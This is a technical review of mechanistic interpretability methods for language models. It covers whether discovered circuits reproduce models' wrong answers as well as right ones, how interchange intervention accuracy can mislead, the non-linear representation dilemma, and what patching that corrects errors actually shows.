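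The docstring task is the main exception. With mean activations, a 500-connection EAP-IG circuit reproduces 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers. Picking at random among the task's 14 candidates would reproduce about 7% of the errors, so this circuit captures much of what makes the model fail. Its F of 0.651 is the lowest of any docstring result, so ranking by F would put the circuit that reproduces the most errors last. The manual docstring circuit has an F of 1.017 and reproduces 35.8% of the errors.

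The gap between the two kinds of agreement can be small because a circuit reproduces the model's correct answers poorly. Replacing mean activations with values from altered prompts shrinks the manual docstring circuit's gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, mainly because correct agreement drops from 77.1% to 47.2%. The circuit's agreement with the model's wrong answers barely improves.

### Why the errors disappear

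Circuits can fail to reproduce a model's mistakes even when the prompts used to find them include many errors. Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the ARC (Challenge) search prompts wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of its connections preserved 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. The benchmark's usual score barely reflects this problem: Gemma's integrated circuit-model distance on this task, measured across circuit sizes, is 0.055, where 0 is perfect. Having too few errors may still matter in the recipient task, where only 135 of the 13,000 search prompts were errors, so a circuit could miss them all and still match the model on almost every prompt.

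All three methods were designed to match the model's full output distribution, so a focus on correct answers does not explain their failure either. A circuit can match that distribution closely on average without matching it on the model's errors. The learned constants also minimise KL divergence from the model, yet they lowered the error agreement of both the manual and ACDC circuits on the recipient task.

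Giving errors more weight in the search makes the circuit reproduce more of the model's errors but fewer of its correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the ACDC search with half of the total weight on errors, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0% and correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At GPT-2 Small's error rate, the new circuit would match about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers in every 100,000 prompts. A search on 500 errors and 500 correct prompts gave similar results, with 44.2% error agreement and 91.4% correct agreement.

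The most serious rival explanation is that the model's wrong answers mostly win by narrow margins. Small random differences between circuit and model overturn narrow answers most easily, so error agreement would be low even if nothing in the circuit favoured the right answer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer whose lead over its nearest competitor was within 0.1 logits of the error's lead.

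| Circuit and replacement | Correct agreement, all prompts | Correct agreement, matched | Error agreement, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, manual, mean | 99.5% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| Recipient, EAP-IG, mean | 99.1% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Recipient, EAP-IG, three-name prompt | 97.8% | 73.4% | 51.8% |
| Docstring, manual, mean | 77.1% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, EAP-IG, mean | 65.6% | 56.7% | 69.4% |

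Near-ties explain very little of the gap for the manual recipient circuit. Random disturbance would overturn narrow right answers about as often as equally narrow wrong ones, but this circuit keeps 95% of the narrow right answers and only 15% of the narrow wrong ones. Nearly all its departures from the model are towards the right name. For EAP-IG with the three-name sentences, near-ties explain more than half of the gap.

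On ARC, the explanation sometimes accounts for the whole gap. A circuit with 2% of Llama's connections preserves 80.0% of the model's right answers on ARC (Challenge), but only 46.7% of those with a narrow margin, which is less than the 54.9% of errors it reproduces. On ARC (Easy), however, Gemma still has gaps of 15 to 21 points after matching, at circuit sizes from 5% to 20%. The subtraction test gives little evidence either way, because only 20 of its 56 errors had a suitable match.

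The circuit may miss some of the model's errors because it lacks the model's simple preference for some answers over others. For Qwen on ARC (Challenge), adding a fixed correction to each answer option's logit raised a small circuit's error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8%, and its correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. Because both improved, the circuit seems to have had the wrong preference among options. But the correction is applied to the circuit's output, so it doesn't identify which component produces the preference in the full model. On the recipient task, replacement activations taken from error prompts also raised error agreement, but a control that added a constant to the giver's logit raised it at least as much.

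### Putting the errors back

If the manual recipient circuit omits the components that cause the model's errors, restoring those components should bring the errors back. Zhang and colleagues searched for them.

1. They started from the published circuit and listed 3,574 possible additions. Each one restores the output of a single attention head at one kind of position, such as the recipient's name or the last word, where the published circuit uses a mean.
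2. On 42,584 training prompts, 463 of them errors, they used gradients to estimate which additions would move the circuit towards the model's wrong name on the errors and keep the right name elsewhere.
3. They tested the most promising additions exactly, alone and in groups. The score for each attempt was its error agreement, minus a heavy penalty if correct agreement fell by more than half a point and a small charge for size.
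4. On 17,416 separate prompts, they looked for the smallest extension that kept at least 90% of the best gain in error agreement while staying within the half-point limit. They then removed additions until no removal they tried would satisfy both conditions. This left 63.
5. They fixed the result and ran it on 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors.

Error agreement on the new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, or from 32 errors to 169, while correct agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The extended circuit matched 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers, a net gain of 31 matches, even though errors were under 1% of the prompts.

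That margin is small. On a further 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the limit set in the search. If the model made errors as often on these prompts as on the earlier ones, the extended circuit would have lost about 44 of the model's right answers and gained fewer than 30 of its errors. The extended circuit still reproduces the model's mistakes far better than the original circuit does, but its overall agreement with the model may be no higher than the original's.

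Two controls help to show what the 63 additions contribute. The first used random extensions with the same structure, which had error agreement between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. Restoring almost any set of heads recovers some errors, so 75.1% should be compared with roughly 30%, not 14%. The second control kept the original circuit unchanged and added a constant to the giver's logit, chosen to produce the same loss of correct agreement. It reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. A general bias towards the giver is therefore not enough to explain the 75.1%, and the added heads must carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

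The extension also improves agreement when the replacement activations come from three-name sentences, which the search had not used. Agreement on errors rises from 40.9% to 60.9%, and agreement on correct answers rises from 91.4% to 97.7%.

### How the wrong name wins

One of GPT-2 Small's errors is to complete "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney" instead of "Sara". In the published account, *Name Mover* heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence into the answer, and *S-Inhibition* heads use the repetition of the giver's name to reduce the Name Mover heads' attention to it. An attention head reads most from the positions whose *keys* best match the *query* at its own position, so a change in either the keys or the query can lead the model to output the wrong name.

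In the first mechanism that Zhang and colleagues traced, the added heads change the Name Movers' queries. They bring in information about the object, here the bone, which alters what the S-Inhibition heads pass on. The Name Movers then attend more to the giver and copy the wrong name. When the researchers patched only this altered inhibition signal into the original circuit's Name Mover queries, the circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors.

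To check that the object was responsible, they replaced the information that the added heads read from it with information from a prompt that was identical except that the object was "a snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the test but held the S-Inhibition outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so most of the object's influence passes through the S-Inhibition heads. The experiment does not show why a bone, unlike a snack, misleads the model.

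The second mechanism changes the keys. Five heads in the first layer alter the representation of the recipient's name, and later MLP blocks process it further. The ordinary Name Movers then read less from that name, and *Negative Name Movers*, which lower the logit of whatever name they read, read more from it, so both changes favour the giver. Patching the altered keys at the recipient's position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching them at other positions reproduced none. At least 18 errors can arise through either mechanism, since 120 and 35 add up to 18 more than 137.

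The traces cover only the recovered errors, leaving 56 of the 225 test errors unexplained. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanisms operate in other circuits or tasks, and they do not offer a general repair. They describe exact error reproduction as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit meant to explain a model's behaviour.

### Starting from the errors

Other researchers have started from particular failures and looked for their causes, without first checking whether a circuit reproduces them. One of these studies, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), also found that how often the model fails at the recipient task depends on the object. The researchers tested GPT-2 Small on 300 such sentences with eight different objects. The model failed on 42 of 45 prompts when the object was "the keys", and on 19 of 255 with the other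 seven objects.

These are probably not the same kind of error. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write freely and counted an answer as correct only if its first word was the recipient's name. Accuracy was 79.7%. When Zhang and colleagues offered only the two names, accuracy was above 99%. In most of the failures on "the keys", the model may therefore have written a word other than the two names while still giving the recipient's name a higher probability than the giver's. A circuit scored on the two names cannot explain such a failure, because the model made no mistake by that measure.

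They also looked inside the network for the cause of the failures, using a *sparse autoencoder*, which re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Of the 24,576 features, the one that best separated failures from successes had the automatically generated label "cryptographic keys" and was about 56 times more active on failed prompts. One can imagine that the model mistakes door keys for encryption keys and loses track of the people.

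The controls did not support that explanation. Removing the feature's contribution lowered accuracy on the keys prompts from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one prompt. The raw activations predicted failure as well as the best hundred features. In five repetitions with newly generated prompts, "the keys" always caused a failure rate of at least 75%, but this feature ranked first only once. The word's effect is reliable, but its mechanism is still unknown. It could lie in an earlier layer or be spread over several features.

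Agents that act over many steps are harder still. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it navigated live websites by choosing from a list of available actions. In 32.6% of 2,071 steps, it chose an action that was not on the list, often a search box that the page did not have. A simple classifier reading the model's activations could predict this before the model wrote anything, with an AUC of 0.80. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing.)

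Aghzal and colleagues had little success finding the components responsible for invented actions. The best of the many combined adjustments they tried to attention heads and MLP blocks fixed 8.9% of these errors. They could also make valid actions fail by amplifying single MLP blocks, but the resulting errors were unlike the model's natural ones. The natural errors were sensible requests such as "Search make, model, or keyword", whereas one amplified block produced "VA R-1000000000...". Because an intervention can make a model fail without reproducing its natural mistakes, the test should require the same wrong answer.

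They could not build good pairs of prompts either. When they removed the valid action that the model had chosen, it invented one only 38% of the time. The two runs soon led to different pages, and at the next step the model chose the same action in both runs in just 28% of pairs. Patching needs two runs that differ in one known respect, and after a single step these runs differed in others too.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) found that Llama3-8B solves arithmetic problems through many small rules of thumb, each implemented by a neuron in an MLP block. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron raises the logits of all answers between 150 and 180. The model answers correctly when enough of these rules raise the right answer's logit. The circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, but the researchers found and tested it only on prompts that the model answered correctly, so it is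 unknown how often the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes.

To see why the method sometimes fails, they compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. Slightly more rules applied to the failed sums, but the rules' total support for the right answer was somewhat lower on those sums than on the successful ones. The result is modest, the sample is small, and they compared prompts without intervening on the errors. The difference in support also explains only why the model didn't write the right number. Predicting which wrong number it will write would require adding up the support for every competing answer.

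Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, predicted errors from a mechanism they had found on correct answers. They gave four small models short worked solutions and asked whether each was valid. The models could usually spot the error in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Using only the pairs of prompts that a model judged correctly, the researchers found a circuit containing *consistency heads*, which attend strongly when the digits in the sum match the digits in the conclusion.

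This suggests that the models look for a mismatch and do not check the addition. If so, they should accept "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples," and they mostly did. Qwen-2.5-1.5B correctly handled only 12.4% of pairs containing such a consistent error, compared with about 60% for errors that created a mismatch, even though all four models could do the sums perfectly. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that the correct sum becomes readable only in higher layers, after the check has taken place, and that patching six consistency heads could change the verdict.

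### Whether a circuit has to explain errors

A researcher whose circuit doesn't reproduce a model's mistakes can answer that it was never meant to explain them. Nikankin and colleagues used only correctly completed prompts so that their circuit would contain only the components responsible for correct arithmetic. By the same reasoning, the recipient circuit describes how GPT-2 Small finds the recipient, so it need not account for an odd effect of the word "bone".

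This argument has some merit. The 63 additions more than triple the number of head positions in the recipient circuit to account for under 1% of prompts. Most people who want to know how the model does the task would prefer the shorter description. The consistency heads also show that a mechanism found on right answers can predict wrong ones, perhaps better than one found by searching over the errors.

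But this reply holds only if the circuit reaches its right answers in the same way as the model, and it may not. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the recipient circuit on variants of the task, including one in which both names are repeated, so repetition no longer identifies the giver. The circuit did much better than the full model. In the full model, one inhibition head divided its attention between the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it concentrated on the giver, which made the problem easy. The paper attributes this difference to the ablation and concludes that the model does not solve the task this way. When a circuit succeeds where its model fails, the ablation used to test it may therefore be the cause.

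The model's errors and its correct answers also share more of the same components than the reply suggests. In the first traced mechanism, the same S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads produce both the right name and the wrong one, depending on the information they receive. Restoring the omitted heads also improved correct agreement by 6 points when the replacement activations came from three-name sentences. Some of the omitted heads therefore apparently matter when the model is right as well, although a random extension of the circuit might also have improved correct agreement.

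Researchers in the field mostly say that a circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) says that an ideal circuit does this and need not achieve the best task score. Yet it measures this with normalised faithfulness, which compares only averages. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) draws the same distinction but compares the circuit with the model on each prompt before averaging, for example by taking the absolute difference between their scores.

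The reply is weaker when the model is wrong more often. For GPT-2 Small choosing between two names, a circuit for the right answers describes over 99% of what the model does. For Gemma-2 2B on ARC (Challenge), it would describe 60%, and calling it an account of how Gemma answers science questions would be misleading. In both cases, researchers can still claim to explain only the right answers, as long as they report correct agreement, say that the claim excludes errors, and don't then use the circuit to diagnose a failure.

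The broader claim requires both figures, because high error agreement alone is just as easy to achieve. For example, a circuit that always named the giver would reproduce all 884 of GPT-2 Small's errors but none of its correct answers.

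## When a proposed algorithm fits only some inputs

Puyin and colleagues measured an IIA of 0.78 using only prompts that the network answered correctly. At least four different situations could produce that score. The table gives an example of each, assuming a true/false task on which a swap gives the predicted answer half the time even when the hypothesis does not apply.

| Situation | Example with an IIA of about 0.78 | Evidence for it |
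|---|---|---|
| The algorithm holds on a subset of inputs | Swaps work between any two inputs from one 75% of the dataset | Every failure involves an input from the other 25% |
| The network uses a second algorithm on the rest | The same as above | A different algorithm succeeds on the other 25% |
| The chosen activations hold only part of the variable | The patch carries the variable in 56% of swaps | The score rises when the patch covers more dimensions or another position |
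| The model fails the task on some inputs | It computes the variable correctly on 88% of inputs and uses it correctly on 88% | Failures involve inputs that the unaltered model answers wrongly |

To tell these apart, the researcher needs the model's unaltered answer to every input and the result of every individual swap. She also needs to try a larger patch and rival algorithms. A larger patch can raise the score by copying the source's answer, so if the hypothesis concerns an intermediate variable, she should check pairs where the predicted answer differs from the source's.

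### Several algorithms in one network

A proposed algorithm can fit only some inputs even when the network never makes a mistake. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small until it could perfectly add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. They wrote seven candidate algorithms, each with one intermediate variable. In three algorithms the variable is one of the input numbers, in another three it is the sum of two of them, and in the last it is the total.

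They searched for each variable in all 12 layers with distributed alignment search (DAS). Like the Boundless DAS used on Alpaca, DAS learns a rotation of the activations, but the researcher sets the number of dimensions to exchange. In layers 1 to 4, the single-number algorithms had high IIA. In the layers after that, the single-number and two-number algorithms fitted partially, and by layer 11 only the total fitted. X + Y fitted better than the other pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at Y it can use information from X but not from Z.

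The total had perfect IIA in every layer, but this is almost no evidence of how the network adds. Any set of activations that fully determines the answer, such as the whole final state, will pass the test. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model and use it for inputs they cannot otherwise explain.

Their *combined causal model* sorts inputs into groups and activates a different variable in each. For example, it might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once when X is larger. The variables belonging to the other algorithms take a null value. The *strength* of a combined model is the share of inputs that it explains with something other than the trivial model:

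strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

If 200 of the 1,000 possible additions go to the trivial model, the strength is 0.8. Faithfulness is the IIA within the groups. Assigning everything to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness and zero strength, while assigning everything to X + Y gives full strength but only partial faithfulness. Pîslar and colleagues calculate the options in between as follows:

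1. For each non-trivial algorithm, they test every pair of inputs in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both swaps work, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. They choose a minimum IIA, such as 0.95. For each algorithm, they rank the inputs by how well they pair with others, then build a group from the top of the ranking while its average pair score stays at or above the minimum.
3. The algorithm with the largest group keeps those inputs. They repeat the search on the remaining inputs.
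4. Any inputs that no algorithm can take go to the trivial model.

In layer 7 of the addition network, combinations of algorithms explained more inputs than single algorithms did when the minimum IIA was between 0.9 and 1. At a minimum of 0.8, single algorithms explained as many inputs as combinations did.

The second task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", which have 64 possible forms. The network again learned the task perfectly. It could work from the inside out or first move the outer "not" inside the brackets, which turns this example into "X or not Y". In layer 10, no single algorithm in the reported comparisons covered more than about half of the inputs with perfect faithfulness, but two combinations of algorithms covered 75% and 88%.

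Some of this gain is automatic, because the first round of the search selects the largest group that any single algorithm can explain and later rounds can only add to it. A combination therefore always covers at least as many inputs as its best single algorithm. The scores also exclude swaps between groups. If two equal groups cover 75% of the inputs, the pairs within them make up only about 28% of all pairs. And because the same swaps determine both the groups and their scores, the inputs in a group may have nothing in common except that swaps between them happened to work. There are only 64 possible expressions, so no new inputs are left to check this on, but a simple rule that describes the groups would be some reassurance.

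### Finding a rule for the groups

Puyin and colleagues look for such a rule. Their logic task gives the network six tokens and asks whether "(A and B) or C" is true. A means that the third and fifth tokens differ, B that the first and sixth differ, and C that the second and fourth match. Each is true half the time. The method has four steps:

1. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
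2. They use DAS to look for activations that hold the final answer. It found a nearly perfect match at the last position, and an earlier candidate in layer 7 with an IIA of 0.78.
3. They test the earlier candidate on every pair of inputs from a sample and link two inputs if the swap works in both directions. They then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs have a link. The search starts separately from each of the ten inputs with the most links, and at each step it adds the input that keeps this share highest. They remove the largest group found and can then search the rest for another.
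4. They train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

"A and B" was false in the main group and true in the other. When "A and B" is false, the answer to the whole formula is C, so activations that hold only C can look the same as activations that hold the answer. Swaps between the groups can reveal the difference. Suppose "A and B" is false in the base input and true in the source input, and C is false in both. The source's answer is true, so the hypothesis predicts that the network will answer "true" after the patch. But if the patch carries only C, the network will answer "false".

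If the activations hold exactly C, the swap succeeds whenever C is true in the source, which is half the time. When C is false, the swap succeeds only if "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which happens 62.5% of the time. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81. This is close to the measured 0.78, so the missing "A and B" could account for most of the failures.

One classifier used the truth values of A, B and C, and another used features from a sparse autoencoder. Both could predict which group an unseen input belonged to, and their predictions largely agreed. Puyin and colleagues then treated "A and B" as a separate variable and repeated the procedure. An early, imperfect candidate for this variable split the inputs again, this time according to A. They concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C" in that order and does not use the equivalent formula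 "(A or C) and (B or C)".

High IIA within a group can still be easy to achieve. In the group where "A and B" is true, the final answer is always "true", so even a patch that does nothing passes every test. In the main group, C and the final answer always have the same value, so swaps within the group cannot show whether the activations hold C or the final answer.

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, describes a similar problem. In its example, two inputs are always equal, but only one affects the output. An abstraction that identifies the wrong input as the cause still satisfies the formal definition, and the mistake shows only when the inputs differ. A commenter suggested adding to the explanation the condition that the inputs are equal. The post's author replied that this would make the explanation's predictions correct but wouldn't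 make it a good account of the mechanism. Likewise, the description "these activations hold the answer" predicts correctly in the main logic group, but swaps between groups suggest it is wrong.

### Entity binding and factual recall

The method also worked on a task where the researchers had not designed the computation. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question such as "Who filled a cup?" They hypothesized that the model first finds the position of the relevant statement and then looks up the name there. If the source question concerns the second statement, the patched model should name the person in the second statement of the base prompt.

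Puyin and colleagues tested pairs from 512 correctly answered prompts by copying the whole activation vector at the last token in layer 15. Only 24% of pairs worked in both directions. The main group was mostly questions about the first three statements or the last one, and the hypothesis usually failed for questions about the middle statements. Earlier research had found the same pattern by comparing positions by hand.

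New prompts selected by a classifier given only the statement's position had an IIA of 90%, and 81% of pairs worked in both directions. For a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features, the figures were 98% and 97%. These results are better evidence than those from the logic groups, because many of the swaps should change the answer. If the questions are spread evenly over the four favoured positions, three quarters of the pairs involve different positions.

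The factual-recall experiment was less successful. Llama-3.1 8B completed sentences about the language spoken in a city. The researchers used a version of DAS designed to change one attribute of a city without changing others, such as its country and time zone. On new pairs, the IIA for language was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs had links. Most links fell within two groups, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%. The remaining cities formed a mixed group in which few swaps worked. A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features reproduced the grouping with 90% accuracy.

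Puyin and colleagues conclude that the method failed to isolate language in general and preserved only a few coarse clusters. Even the 98% may overstate the method's success, because when both cities are English-speaking, the answer should stay "English", and a patch with no effect would give the same result. Swaps between cities with different languages are the useful test, and the method mostly failed on those.

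### If the wrong answers stay in

In the logic and entity-binding experiments, the models made so few errors that discarding them removed very little data. With a less reliable model, the choice to keep or discard errors would largely determine the groups. Suppose errors are kept, the model is 65% accurate, its errors are independent, and the hypothesis correctly describes how it works when it succeeds. The model answers both inputs correctly in 42% of pairs, and most of the links come from these pairs. The largest dense group would then consist mainly of inputs that the model answers correctly. The classifier would learn to predict the model's errors, but a researcher might think it had learned where the algorithm stops applying.

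A researcher could still keep the model's wrong answers if she recorded which inputs they came from. The proposed algorithm may describe the model's successes well if the model answers wrongly almost every input that the algorithm doesn't fit. If the model answers many of those inputs correctly, it probably reaches some right answers in another way.

She should also keep the two directions separate. If a wrong input fails as a source but works as a base when it receives a value from a correct input, its error is probably in the variable that the patch replaces. If it works as a source but fails as a base, the error probably comes later. Puyin and colleagues link neither of these pairs, and Pîslar and colleagues give both of them a score of 0.5, so neither graph distinguishes the two cases.

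The researcher can also include a wrong algorithm among the candidates. For a model that sometimes fails to carry, they could test ordinary addition alongside addition without carrying. Pîslar and colleagues require the algorithms in a combined model to have the same inputs and outputs, but not to be correct. If addition without carrying fits the wrong answers and predicts new ones, it explains errors that keeping only correct answers would have removed. But with enough candidates, some algorithm will fit almost any small group of inputs by chance, so the researcher needs to test it on new prompts.

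### Perfect scores from networks that cannot do the task

Researchers can make a hypothesis more flexible by adding algorithms or by allowing more freedom in how its variables correspond to activations. An *alignment map* is a reversible function that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates between two runs, then reverses the function to get activations that the network can use. DAS allows only rotations and similar linear maps.

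Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network perfectly, provided that five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite pieces of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
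- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible answer without a tie.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that works much like a lookup table. Because every input produces different activations, the map can give each input a code in which each coordinate alone identifies the input. Swapping coordinates between two codes creates a combination that no ordinary input produces. The map can send that combination to any unused activations, including ones that make the remaining layers give the answer the algorithm predicts. The map contains the algorithm's predictions, so the fit is not evidence of how the network normally works.

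The fifth condition is necessary because the map cannot change the answer when there is no swap, so the network must already agree with the algorithm. The theorem therefore does not cover networks that fail the task. Sutter and colleagues tested such networks.

Sutter and colleagues used the recipient task and four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. They trained a reversible neural network as the alignment map instead of a rotation. Only the two larger models learned the task during their own training, but with the flexible map, the algorithm could be made to fit models of all four sizes. The fit was perfect even for models with random weights. Oddly, the algorithm fit the two smaller models less well after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest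 that late training may have made the relevant information harder for the map to extract.

In the 410-million-parameter model, the result depended on the map. The model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map produced nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including those before the model could do the task. With a linear map, IIA roughly followed the model's task accuracy and was nearly perfect only when training was complete.

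Sutter and colleagues also tested a small network whose task is to determine whether two pairs of vectors either both match or both differ. With random weights and the most complex map, IIA exceeded 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. But even with a flexible map, IIA stayed near 50% for an algorithm that stores the whole first vector as its intermediate variable. On its training data, this map reached more than 99% IIA with 1,000 examples but at most 55% with 1.28 million. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but training may not find it.

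### Replies to the dilemma

One reply is that these maps are overfitted, so researchers should test them on new data. Sutter and colleagues partly agree, and describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a map for the recipient task on one set of names and tested it on different names, IIA was low. But the high scores in their main experiments also came from test data that the search had not used. An ordinary held-out set would not have exposed the problem because it contained familiar names in new prompts, so researchers need to test with values absent from the map's training data.

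Researchers can also allow only linear maps, as DAS does. This prevents the kind of lookup table used in the proof, and the Pythia results suggest that it makes IIA more sensitive to what the model has learned. But a low score might mean only that the network stores the variable non-linearly, which Sutter and colleagues note several studies have found. They say that their results make it tempting to favour linear maps, but that they cannot justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored above the model's task accuracy, which suggests that even these maps may learn some of the task. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise examining how the score changes as the map becomes more complex.

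Other published replies address the narrower criticism that patching part of an activation can change the answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. According to Sutter and colleagues, the defenders argue that this effect may result from particular ways of evaluating patches and that it depends on how one defines causation. Neither argument explains why a network with random weights can score 100%.

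### Interpreting IIA without task competence

If a network cannot do the task, a high IIA shows that its activations distinguish the relevant inputs and that suitable changes to those activations can produce the right answers. Both can be true of a random network, because random layers tend to preserve differences between inputs and the search can find changes that push the output towards a chosen answer. A high IIA therefore does not show that the network computes the proposed variable or would use it without the intervention.

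The most direct control is to repeat the entire search on an untrained network with the same architecture, map and training data. If the trained network scores 0.90 and the untrained one 0.55, training has probably made the variable easier to find. If both score 1.00, the experiment cannot distinguish them, so the researcher needs a simpler map. In the earlier Alpaca experiment, the untrained network scored 69% even with a linear map, so this control is useful for DAS too.

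She should then test the map on new names or numbers, and report results separately for swaps that should change the answer. Testing maps of varying complexity would show whether the fit depends on a very flexible map. Research on *probes*, classifiers trained to read information from activations, suggests also measuring how well the method can memorise arbitrary answers. In the recipient task, for example, she could assign each pair of names a random answer and train the map to produce it. If the map succeeds, its score on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

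If the researcher trains the map on prompts that the model answers wrongly, with the task labels as targets, the map may learn to correct the model's errors itself. She can avoid this by training the map only on prompts that the model answers correctly, freezing it, and then testing it on prompts that the model answers wrongly. A score well above that of a patch with no effect would suggest that the model represents the variable in a similar way when it fails. A low score would be harder to interpret, since the variable could be absent, have the wrong value or be stored elsewhere.

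## What it shows when an intervention corrects a wrong answer

When a patch turns a wrong answer into the right one, researchers often conclude that the model had the information it needed but failed to use it. This conclusion is more ambitious than one based on restoring heads to a circuit until it reproduces the model's errors, because it also implies that the model could have done better with what it already represented.

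Other explanations fit the same result. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Milan". A researcher copies an activation into this run from the model's run on "The Pantheon is in", which it correctly completes with "Rome", and the answer changes to "Rome". The copied activation may have contained the answer itself, in which case the patch would also produce "Rome" for "The Louvre is in". Or "Milan" may have scored only slightly higher than "Rome", so that almost any disturbance would have reversed their order. The patch may also have changed the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use, much as a flexible alignment map can produce a high IIA in a network that cannot do the task.

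### Right probes and wrong answers

*Causal Tongue-Tie* argues that models often represent the answer to a causal question without outputting it. It mainly uses questions from CLadder, a benchmark of short causal stories. In 80 items, the evidence contradicts common sense, such as by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer, and the model should answer from the evidence. Instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters had yes/no accuracy of 35% to 53% on these items. A linear probe on activations at the last prompt token was at least 96.9% accurate in every model, although its training examples all agreed with common sense.

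The probe result shows that something related to the answer can be read from the activations, but it does not establish that the model has worked out the answer in a form it could use. The paper reports that the label the probe learned was partly confounded with the format of the question. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probes trained on one wording and tested on another averaged only 67%, and several combinations were at chance.

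The paper therefore also intervenes on this model. At layer 27, the last layer, it finds the main direction along which the activations for a question differ from those for the same question with cause and effect reversed. Removing that direction reduced the KL divergence between the output probabilities for the two questions by 96%. Removing a direction computed from nonsense stories reduced it by 32%, and removing a random direction did not reduce it. The paper concludes that the model uses the direction. But the two outputs were likely to become similar whatever the earlier layers had done, because the paper computed the direction from the differences within such pairs and removed it just before the output.

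Moving the activation along the direction did not improve the answers. Setting the activation's value along the direction to the average for commonsense questions changed accuracy on the 80 items from 50.0% to 51.2%, and a larger push gave 48.7%. With only 80 items, changes of less than about ten points are too small to interpret.

Replacing the whole activation had a larger effect. For 42 items that the model had answered wrongly, the paper replaced the last token's activation at layer 27 with one from a donor, a commonsense question that the model had answered correctly. In 40 of the 42 pairs, the item's story and the donor's had the same causal structure.

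| Replacement activation | Items corrected | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 42 | 0% | |
| The item's own activation | 0 of 42 | 0% | |
| Its own activation plus the average difference from the donors | 8 of 42 | 19.0% | 10–31% |
| Activation from a random other item | 13 of 42 | 31.0% | 17–45% |
| Activation from the matched donor | 24 of 42 | 57.1% | 43–71% |

### Starting from zero

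The 42 items were selected because the model had answered them incorrectly, so accuracy on them started at zero and could only stay the same or rise. If an intervention erased all the model's information about the story and made it answer yes or no at random, it would correct about 21 of them. A researcher who tested only these items would conclude that the intervention had repaired half the errors. But it would also make the model answer incorrectly on about 19 of the 38 items it had originally got right, so accuracy over all 80 would rise only from 47.5% to 50%.

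This is a form of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme result to look more ordinary when measured again. When answers are sampled, rerunning the model without an intervention corrects some of its failures, and it also produces wrong answers on some items that had passed a correct-only filter. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, patching in the item's own activation corrected none of the 42 errors, so neither rerunning the model nor the patching procedure itself explains the improvement there.

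The comparison with random donors is more informative than the 57.1%, because the random-donor condition also started from zero. Matched donors corrected 11 more items, a difference of 26 points. Treating the two conditions as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 47 points for that difference. The matched donors probably did better, but the experiment is too small to measure the difference precisely.

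Even this comparison does not rule out that the patch pushes the model towards one answer regardless of the item. In the paper's main run, the model answered "yes" to 70% of the 80 items, although "yes" was right for only 47.5%. It got half the items right, so 29 of its 40 errors were a wrong "yes". If the 42 patched items had a similar mix, a patch that always produced "no" would correct roughly 70% of them, more than the matched donors did, without using any information about the stories.

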